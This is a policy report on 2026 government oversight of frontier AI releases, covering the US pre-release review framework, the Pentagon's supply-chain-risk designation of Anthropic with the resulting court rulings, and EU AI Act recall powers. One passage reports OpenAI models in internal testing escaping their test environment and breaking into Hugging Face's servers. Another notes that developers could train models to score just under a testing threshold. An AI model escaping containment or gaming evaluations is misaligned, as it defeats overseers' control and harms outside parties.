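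The staged release probably hurt OpenAI mainly by giving its competitors an advantage. Anthropic's best public model, Fable 5, returned on July 1 and was on sale for eight days while most customers still could not use Sol. Meta and SpaceXAI released updated models in the week of OpenAI's launch. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could also slow US developers in general and help their Chinese rivals. A two-week delay is weak evidence for that, though the effects of repeated delays might add up.

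If the government is going to intervene, it does less damage by doing so before launch. But a quiet request before launch puts much less pressure on officials to settle the matter, because people who have never had a model seldom know what they are missing. The Fable 5 shutdown, by contrast, led to an open letter, questions from Congress and a lawsuit within two weeks, which all put pressure on officials. A request also leaves no order that a customer could ask a judge to set aside.

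### Whether OpenAI could have refused

OpenAI presented its decision as voluntary but criticized the process. It wrote that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, developers, cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI said it had agreed because a limited preview was the strongest path to a broad release within weeks. It also expected the executive order of June 2 to lead to a more regular process.

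That reasoning implies that refusing would have meant a longer wait. Twelve days before Altman told his staff about the request, the Commerce Department had taken a rival's best models off the market in an evening. Those models were still offline, and Lutnick, who had signed the letter, was now on the phone to Altman. Lutnick hardly needed to threaten OpenAI with the same treatment, and no one has reported that he did.

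OpenAI, however, had started working with officials on the release before the order against Anthropic, and had already planned to stagger it to some extent. Altman also had his own reason to want outside testing. He told CNBC that a company that wants broad access to powerful models has to be confident in its safety claims, or the public will quickly become uneasy. He called the government's technical ability impressive and the process productive, and said such testing was good as long as it was "understandable, fair, quick".

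By that standard, the GPT-5.6 review was fairly quick. Outsiders could not understand it, and without published criteria, no one can judge whether it was fair. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that officials were deciding company by company who got the newest model, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, called the result an informal licensing regime with no consistent rules.

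Pressure to comply probably influenced OpenAI more than the company has publicly acknowledged, but OpenAI was also willing to cooperate, and it is hard to tell from outside how much each mattered. By September OpenAI had put another model, Astra, through the government's voluntary review. In an interview for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman confirmed that the company had been free to decline, "but we of course did it."

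## The unpublished US framework for reviewing models before release

OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 partly because it expected a more regular process to replace them. President Trump had ordered such a process on June 2, ten days before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic. His order, Executive Order 14409, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary system for testing the most capable models before release. They met the deadline, but the White House has not published the framework. The order is public, and people who attended briefings have described parts of the framework to reporters.

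### What the order provides

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave two jobs to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The first was to build a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how well AI models can hack. The agencies would use it to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that determination after consulting other officials.

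The order does not define a covered model in any other way, a gap that the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out to Congress. The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen would fall below the threshold.

The second job was to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

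1. ask the government whether a model under development is covered
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners"
3. work with the government to choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model. Press accounts often say they end at the public launch. If a developer hands over a model on September 1 and the government uses the whole period, banks, power companies and other partners could start using it on October 1. The order sets no limit on how long they have it before everyone else does, so the public might wait until November or later. The GPT-5.6 release followed roughly this pattern.

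It is also unclear whether anyone else may test the model during those 30 days. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), filed by the non-profit group as it sues to obtain the framework, describes the government's access as exclusive, but the order does not use that word. An outside tester such as the UK AI Security Institute would have to wait if it counts as another trusted partner. Conner lists sharing models with foreign governments among the questions the White House has left open.

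#### The clause that rules out licensing

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the June 12 export controls starkly contradict this promise.

They were hard to reconcile with its spirit, but the clause limits only what officials can do under section 3, and a later clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore still use export law, as far as that law reaches AI models. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that wanted to sue because officials had made the voluntary process compulsory would need another legal basis.

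Just Security argues that the administration could not have set up mandatory permits by executive order, because the courts would have immediately blocked an order without a plausible basis in statute. An informal system is therefore safer for the government than a formal one, since it gives a judge less to strike down.

#### How the draft shrank

The White House had scrapped a longer version in May, after weeks of internal conflict. That draft seems to have proposed 90 days of testing, which was probably voluntary, although The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* calls it mandatory. Tech Policy Press compared the draft with the signed order and found that both described the framework as voluntary and ruled out licensing, although some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new drugs. According to a New York Times account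 relayed in techyes' *Trump ai executive order*, companies could have volunteered their models between 14 and 90 days before release.

The cut therefore shortened the review without changing its legal force. It also seems to have removed the minimum length, since a developer that gave officials two days with a model would still be within "up to 30 days".

### The framework finished in August

Officials could build on existing testing agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to let CAISI examine their models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Semafor reported that people expected the new framework to mirror the evaluations already under way.

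Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft before the deadline, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports. On August 4, White House staff went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

No public list shows which companies signed up. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. But on the day of the meeting, Forlini (2026) wrote in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that it was unclear whether the text was final. Agreement in a meeting may also be much weaker than a signed commitment to submit every model.

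Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from people who spoke to Axios and to Nolan after that meeting.

| Question | The order of June 2 | What sources said about the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Those above a classified threshold of hacking ability | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, with no clear definition of either |
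| Who reviews them? | The NSA director determines which models are covered | Officials from various parts of the administration, with no single agency in charge |
| At what point? | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Within a 30-day period, using a version as close to launch as possible |
| How does the government protect the model? | Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
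| Who are the trusted partners? | Organisations that the developer and the government choose together | No known list or criteria |
| What happens if officials object? | Nothing specified | Nothing reported |

The last row shows the biggest gap. The classified benchmark tests whether a model is dangerous enough to review, not whether its safeguards are good enough for release. A model can be "covered" without any known standard for it to pass or fail. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, adds that nobody outside the process knows when the 30 days start, what would justify an extension or what happens when they run out. If officials still had doubts on the thirtieth day, the developer could presumably launch anyway, but would be taking a risk.

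#### Limits on the developer's own staff

Nolan interprets the limits on employees' access to mean that a developer's own staff would have to use the model less while the government examined it. If she is right, this could be the most burdensome part of the framework. Companies use their newest models in their own work, and they spend the last weeks before a launch testing and repairing safeguards. Losing access for a month would interfere with both.

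The safety argument for such limits is that a model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. In July, OpenAI models in internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review that starts shortly before launch comes too late to prevent such an accident. Protect Democracy also complains that safety researchers cannot find out whether the government tests for this behaviour.

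#### Open-weight models

The framework leaves out open-weight models, and Axios' sources said it explicitly does not restrict them once developers have released them. This is realistic, since Chinese developers would be unlikely to hand their models to the NSA. But the review therefore does not cover the models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that Nolan says worry Washington most.

American developers of open-weight models disagree about whether being excluded from the review helps them. They avoid a month's delay, which could help them catch up with the leaders. But customers may come to prefer closed models that the government has examined, and some of these developers do not know whether they could volunteer a model for review. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview of the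 rules.

### Releases since August

It is hard to tell how the framework works in practice, because companies have said little about the reviews of models released after August 1, and the government has said even less. Protect Democracy alleges in its complaint that officials apply the framework afresh to every new model, but only "on information and belief." Lawyers use that phrase for something they think is true but cannot yet prove.

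Google's Gemini 4 Argon is the best-documented case. Google announced it on September 30 but released it only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company was voluntarily giving the US government early access. Google said it limited the release to keep hackers from misusing the model. Its chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, wrote that releasing abilities at this level safely "requires a phased approach".

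The sequence of government, trusted experts and then perhaps the public closely matches the executive order, but that doesn't show that the order caused it. Anthropic had released Mythos Preview in much the same way in April, before the order existed, and Google had its own reasons to be careful with a model that could help hackers. The delay probably cost Google money, though. Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, notes a long gap at the top of Google's range, so the company had a strong commercial reason to sell the model widely.

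On October 13 Google explained its precautions in a post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers testing by independent groups and a trusted-access scheme called the Fairwind Program. On October 28 Google launched another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, which Deutscher (2026) described as the company's flagship in *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades*. It is unclear how long officials had Argon, whether they asked for any changes, or whether they reviewed Carbon.

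OpenAI's record is harder to interpret. The Astra model that Altman discussed in September had gone through the review, but GPT-6.2 Astra came out about two months later, so he may have meant an earlier version. OpenAI also had a separate reason to slow down, so a later delay would not necessarily be caused by the government. Coleman (2026) reports in *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* that in early August the company said it would roll out its next model more slowly, in the same week that it released more details of the Hugging Face break-in.

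Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. It is unclear whether the government reviewed Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, or whether it delayed or changed either model. A review of Fable 5.2 would not be surprising, because Anthropic had promised officials expanded early access.

### Whether voluntary review amounts to licensing

US developers may legally release a model without government permission, which an ordinary licensing system would forbid. People who call the framework de facto licensing claim that a developer would still be foolish to do so.

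The Center for American Progress gives the fullest version of this argument. It accepts that no single step created a licensing system. But the government has set a threshold, chosen who gets early access and told OpenAI when it could launch broadly. With Fable 5, the government also showed what it can do to a company that displeases it. The group argues that a programme is voluntary in name only when the government punishes companies that do not comply with its requests.

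This organisation is progressive and critical of the administration, but people on the right have made the same charge. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Nolan that officials were creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". A post from the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already made the argument on June 26, the day GPT-5.6's limited release began. Its author had predicted when the order was signed that the testing programme would turn out to be involuntary, and took the Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 cases as proof.

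#### Emil Michael's remarks

Some of the best evidence for this view has come from officials. In October, The Information interviewed Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. He was also a vice chair of the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responsible for relations with AI companies. According to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026), a White House official had already named export controls as a possible means of pressure, and the interviewers asked Michael whether they were an appropriate one.

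Michael said they were. He pointed to past controls on encryption and on foreigners' use of certain technology, and added that the government had other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department. As an example, he said that Anthropic refused to pull back a model after the government learned that someone had jailbroken it, and that the model was under export controls within two hours. He said people could count on the president to "act with urgency should there ever be a real issue".

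Anthropic disputes that it refused to deal with the problem, but that does little to weaken the threat. The official who manages relations with AI companies had publicly described the June order as a template for handling uncooperative companies. Kessler had already reminded Congress in July that BIS had tools to use against companies that ignored the voluntary process. A developer's lawyers would have to take both statements seriously, even if they thought export law did not cover access to a model, because an order can harm the developer before any court rules on it.

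Michael's wording can be read more mildly. A "real issue" suggests a serious security problem, and he did not say that skipping a review would be enough to trigger export controls, though Kessler came closer to saying so.

#### The reply that the government has refused nothing

Defenders of the framework can point out that the government is not known to have formally refused any release, and that the White House denies granting permission for releases. Both cases that critics cite happened before the framework existed, when officials were improvising. The companies had also agreed to government testing, some in 2024 and others in May 2026, before anyone threatened them, so their cooperation since then may be mostly voluntary.

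The lack of refusals gives this reply some support, but less than it seems to. Licensing systems often work through delay and negotiation, and an applicant that expects a refusal may quietly change its plans. The government publishes no outcomes, so a company could withdraw or weaken a model after an official objected without the public learning why. A developer that declined the review, launched a top closed model and suffered no consequences would be better evidence, but none is known to have tried.

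On current evidence, the few companies that build the most capable closed models probably need the government's goodwill to launch them comfortably. "Licensing" is a fair description of how this worked in June and July. Outsiders can't fully support that description for the period since August, because the public record doesn't show whether officials have delayed or changed any model under the new framework.

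A real licensing system would be better for developers in one respect. An agency that issues licences normally has to publish its criteria and explain refusals, and applicants can appeal. De Mooy notes that drug and aviation regulation gives companies such protections. Developers in the voluntary process may bear much of the burden of licensing without any of them.

### The dispute over secrecy

The White House has not publicly explained in detail why it is withholding the framework. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. When Axios asked about this in August, an official replied that just because things were unclassified did not mean officials were going to "broadcast them to everyone." Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would receive the details.

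There are still reasonable arguments for keeping part of the framework secret. If the tests were published, attackers would learn which abilities the government considers most dangerous. Developers could also train a model to do well on the tests, or to score just below the threshold. The review gives officials access to some of the world's most valuable trade secrets, and the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting such details in federal systems could attract hackers.

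These reasons apply to the tests and to what officials learn from them, but much less to the rules of the process, such as how long a review can last or how an organisation becomes a trusted partner. De Mooy compares the framework with export controls on encryption, under which the government published the key lengths that triggered a licence requirement but kept its assessment methods classified. A similar rule for AI could name the kinds of hacking ability that lead to a review without revealing the test questions. An exact threshold may be harder to publish, though, because hacking ability, unlike key length, is not a single number that a developer can look up.

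Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world". Semafor noted that a company that missed the August briefing has to decide whether to opt in to a process it hasn't seen. By September a coalition of groups from the left and the right was asking the White House to publish the framework's text.

The Center for American Progress worries that officials could abuse the framework by giving the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election while denying it to the Democrats, or by delaying a company whose rival has the president's family among its investors. The group presents these as hypotheticals and gives no evidence that either has happened. Its stronger point is that the public would have no way to find out.

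#### The lawsuit and the November refusal

Protect Democracy tried to get the rules through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. On August 7 it asked four agencies for the framework's text, the names of the participants, the terms they had accepted and the legal authority for the programme. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or thresholds. It sued on September 1, arguing that the normal timetables for answering requests were useless when developers release new models every few weeks or months.

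The government responded quickly, and by mid-September it had handed over 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the pages revealed little except that Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

The two sides reached an agreement that month. But in early November the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote to Protect Democracy that it would not produce key documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

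Outsiders have also lost the reports that CAISI used to publish on the models it examined. In June, officials told it to pause them while the government carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal account in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), published on November 8, reported that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. That makes it harder for a developer to tell whether an objection to its model comes from the people who tested it or from the president's advisers.

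## The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic lift limits on military use

In the Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 cases, officials wanted a developer to be more careful with a model. Earlier in 2026, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, had wanted Anthropic to remove limits on military use of its models. As a customer, the Pentagon needed no special legal power to ask. But when Anthropic refused, the Pentagon did much more than take its business elsewhere, and two federal courts have since disagreed about whether its response was legal.

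### The demand and the deadline

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive hacking and analysing foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision.

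In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage limit and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of the limits. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy by requiring an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

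Dario Amodei had a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without supervision, given how serious a mistake would be. On surveillance, he argued that AI can do things existing law was not written to address. For instance, a model could combine scattered records, each legal to hold, into detailed profiles of millions of people. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would not prevent that.

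Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged draft contract language by email for three months. On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 pm on Friday, February 27, to accept the Pentagon's demand. Hegseth said that if it didn't, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and everyone affiliated with it. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

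At 3:47 pm on Friday, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and wrote that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic.

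### Contract terms, usage rules and the model itself

A government that wants fewer restrictions on a model could try to compel three different things:

- **New contract terms.** The developer promises that the military may use the model for anything lawful. This changes what the customer is allowed to do, but the model behaves as before.
- **Removal of usage rules.** The developer deletes its prohibitions from the policy that users accept, including contractors who build the model into their own products.
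- **Retraining.** The developer changes the model so that it stops refusing certain requests.

The Pentagon asked for the first two. For Claude Gov, both were changes only to written terms, because Anthropic could not see how the military used the model and had no technical way to enforce its policy.

Retraining matters when the model itself refuses requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. A contract clause allowing all lawful uses would not have made the model answer, so Anthropic and its partners had to arrange access that suited the agency's work. No Pentagon request to retrain Claude is publicly known, although the Pentagon's court case later came to depend on Anthropic's control over training.

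### Whether the Defense Production Act could force a change

The Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to accept orders that the president considers necessary for national defence and to fill them before other customers' orders. For example, a steelmaker with a long commercial backlog may have to fill an order for tank armour first. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Act against Anthropic, so no court has ruled on whether he could have done so.

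The government would have had a reasonably good case for forcing a change in contract terms. The Act covers services as well as goods, and it applies to any company capable of doing the work. Anthropic was already supplying Claude Gov, and the unrestricted version would have used the same model file. Withholding the next model was probably Anthropic's most effective remedy for a forbidden use, and an order could also have prevented Anthropic from doing so.

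Anthropic's best argument comes from the Commerce Department's rules under the Act, which let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale. The two prohibitions look like established terms because they had applied to the Pentagon's use of Claude from the start. The government could reply that the exception covers terms such as price and payment, and that Anthropic already varied its usage policy between customers. The same arguments apply to the usage rules, which were also contractual.

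Retraining would be much harder to compel. The same rules let a company turn down an order for something it doesn't supply, and a Claude trained to different standards would arguably be a new product. Anthropic could also argue that the First Amendment protects its choices about what a model will and won't write. Ball and Frazier doubted that the Act allowed even compulsory testing, which is a smaller demand. The government's best reply would be that the Act's reach depends on what a company is capable of making, and that Anthropic regularly retrains its models.

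Hegseth's two threats also conflicted. A supplier can be both indispensable and untrustworthy, but the Act would have forced Anthropic to remain a supplier, while the designation forced it out.

### The designation and its effect on contractors

The Pentagon usually gives the supply-chain-risk label to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). It gave Anthropic the label under two separate laws, and the company received both notices on March 4.

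| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on the security of military technology purchases | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Court | A federal district court in California | The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |
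| Latest ruling | Set aside on August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on September 25, 2026 |

Hegseth's post went further than the formal designation. Section 3252 lets the secretary keep a company's products out of sensitive military systems, including products supplied through a subcontractor. Hegseth's post would also have barred a company that makes fighter jet parts from using Claude just for payroll, which section 3252 does not prohibit. Government lawyers later told the judge that the wider ban was no longer part of the case, according to Lawfare's account of the hearing.

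The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and extended the ban to defence contracts. MeriTalk reported that by April, contractors could not use Claude in Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere.

Before the rules were clear, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One partner switched to a rival's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. Its agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, so the pressure came mainly from the risk of losing other customers.

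### The litigation

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 that blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. She left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which then paused the appeal at both sides' request.

On April 8 a D.C. Circuit panel refused to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of a court managing military purchases during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They agreed to expedite the case and heard arguments on May 19.

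#### The California ruling of August 27

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech, and the Fifth by denying it a hearing beforehand. She also held that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump's order had violated the separation of powers.

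The main evidence for the designation was a four-page memo by Michael, dated March 2. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But Anthropic gave uncontradicted evidence that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government backed away from the claim.

Lin also doubted that officials believed their own warning. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." Weeks later, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Mythos Preview.

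#### The D.C. Circuit ruling of September 25

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. The majority held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." It accepted that Anthropic might have no kill switch, but reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever.

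The majority also held that any failure to give notice was harmless because Hegseth later considered Anthropic's objections and rejected them on June 3. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, which has a narrower definition.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" appears in the statute beside words such as "sabotage", so it should mean deliberate deception. Anthropic had stated its limits openly.

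Her objection is strong, because every AI developer shapes its models through training. If that counts as manipulation, the law could apply to any developer the secretary distrusts. The majority could answer that Congress wrote "any person", and that the Pentagon's tests of each new version might miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations. Testing does have that limitation, but it applies equally to models from Anthropic's competitors.

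#### The conflict over free speech

The two courts disagree most directly about why the Pentagon acted. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for advocating AI safety. This finding has some support, since Hegseth tied his threat to the contract and made it two days before Amodei publicly refused.

Lin relied on the officials' own words. Michael's memo attributed the increased risk partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of what its contract required. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms would not have protected the company. If she is right, Anthropic's refusal can't be the whole explanation.

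Anthropic's refusal explains fairly well why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth tried to stop defence contractors from buying it for unrelated work. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the narrower exclusion, which may account for part of the difference between the rulings.

#### The petition for rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that the Pentagon had justified skipping advance notice with a single sentence about urgency. It also complained that an American company had received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist groups, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later former security officials, including former CIA director Leon Panetta, supported the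 request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says the full court will probably grant the petition, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision was known as of early December 2026.

### Whether a supplier should limit lawful military uses

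The Pentagon holds that elected leaders and the law decide what the military may do, and that a supplier should have no veto. Besides this constitutional argument, there is a practical one, which is that a commander in the middle of an operation may have no time to ask a supplier for an exception. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits.

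Michael also cited questions that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Press reports identified the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took the questions as a sign that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic called this a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

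In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Thayer had filed a brief supporting the government.

Anthropic replied that it accepted the military's authority over military decisions and had never tried to limit a particular operation. It presented its limits as facts about what its product could do. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

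This reply works better for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. Anthropic is well placed to answer the technical question of whether Claude can reliably choose targets, but it has no special authority on the political question of whether surveillance law has kept up with AI. A company may still decline to sell a service for political reasons, and Lin noted that the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else.

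### What rivals accepted

Hegseth had told Amodei that other suppliers never raised such concerns. OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's demands, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to staff. He was not a neutral judge, and it is unclear what the layer would prevent. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

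Constantin (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic by September. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon had begun to use frontier models tuned for military work.

### Procurement as leverage

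The Pentagon got the terms it wanted from Anthropic's competitors, without a new law. Anthropic had given up most of its limits in ordinary negotiations, before Hegseth made any threats. The threats won no further concessions, and the Pentagon had to replace a model whose abilities Hegseth had called "exquisite".

A customer can normally put pressure on a seller only by refusing to buy. The designation also let the Pentagon put pressure on Anthropic through companies that sell to the Pentagon, and Hegseth's post tried to extend this to those companies' unrelated business. Courts generally give the government more freedom as a buyer than as a regulator. Lin held that these measures went beyond a buyer's role, so the government could not claim that extra freedom. The designation still left Claude on sale to the public, unlike the export controls that took Fable 5 offline in June.

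Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will also have to choose between accepting the secretary's demands and risking the same label. If the majority's reading survives, developers will have to consider that risk when they write usage rules, including those that sell to defence contractors but not directly to the Pentagon. The Pentagon may rarely need to force anyone to retrain a model, because developers that want its business can build the version it asks for.

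## The European Union's power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model

US officials took Fable 5 offline with an export law that Congress had not written for AI models, but the European Union has a law made for the purpose. Its AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, request that developers restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine developers that refuse. The Commission has had this power since August 2, 2026, and exercises it through a department called the AI Office. The Commission is not known to have requested a recall.

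### Duties on the most capable models

The Act covers general-purpose AI models and puts extra duties on developers of those with "systemic risk". It defines this as a risk that arises from a model's high-impact capabilities and could cause large-scale harm to, for example, public health, security or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI as examples. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) explains that the rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

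Article 55 gives developers of these models four main duties:

- test the model, including by attacking its safeguards
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the servers it runs on from attackers.

Developers don't need approval before a launch. Article 55 requires them to manage the risk, but not to have safeguards that nobody can bypass, so how much is enough is open to argument.

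Most large developers use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, but Meta did not (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Companies that do not sign can expect more questions from the Commission (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

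### From a question to a recall

The Commission would normally start with Article 91, which lets it ask a developer for documents and other information. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. The Act does not set the length of that deadline.

If the answers are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

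The Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), allow it to demand access to source code, model weights and the servers that host the model for these tests, as well as every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the testers do.

Article 93 then lets the Commission request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

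1. steps to comply with the developer's duties
2. mitigation, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk
3. restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

The Commission needs an evaluation before it can request mitigation, but the text sets no such condition for a recall, so on a literal reading the harshest measure is the easiest to justify. A developer would object that the legislators can't have meant this. It could cite a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, which describes recall as a way to enforce a developer's obligations. That suggests the Commission would need to show a breach. EU law also requires measures to be proportionate, so a recall without any testing would be hard to defend except in an emergency.

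The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it requests a measure. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this as the usual course, but the Act leaves it optional. If the developer offers during the dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often promise changes to end an investigation without a finding that they broke the law.

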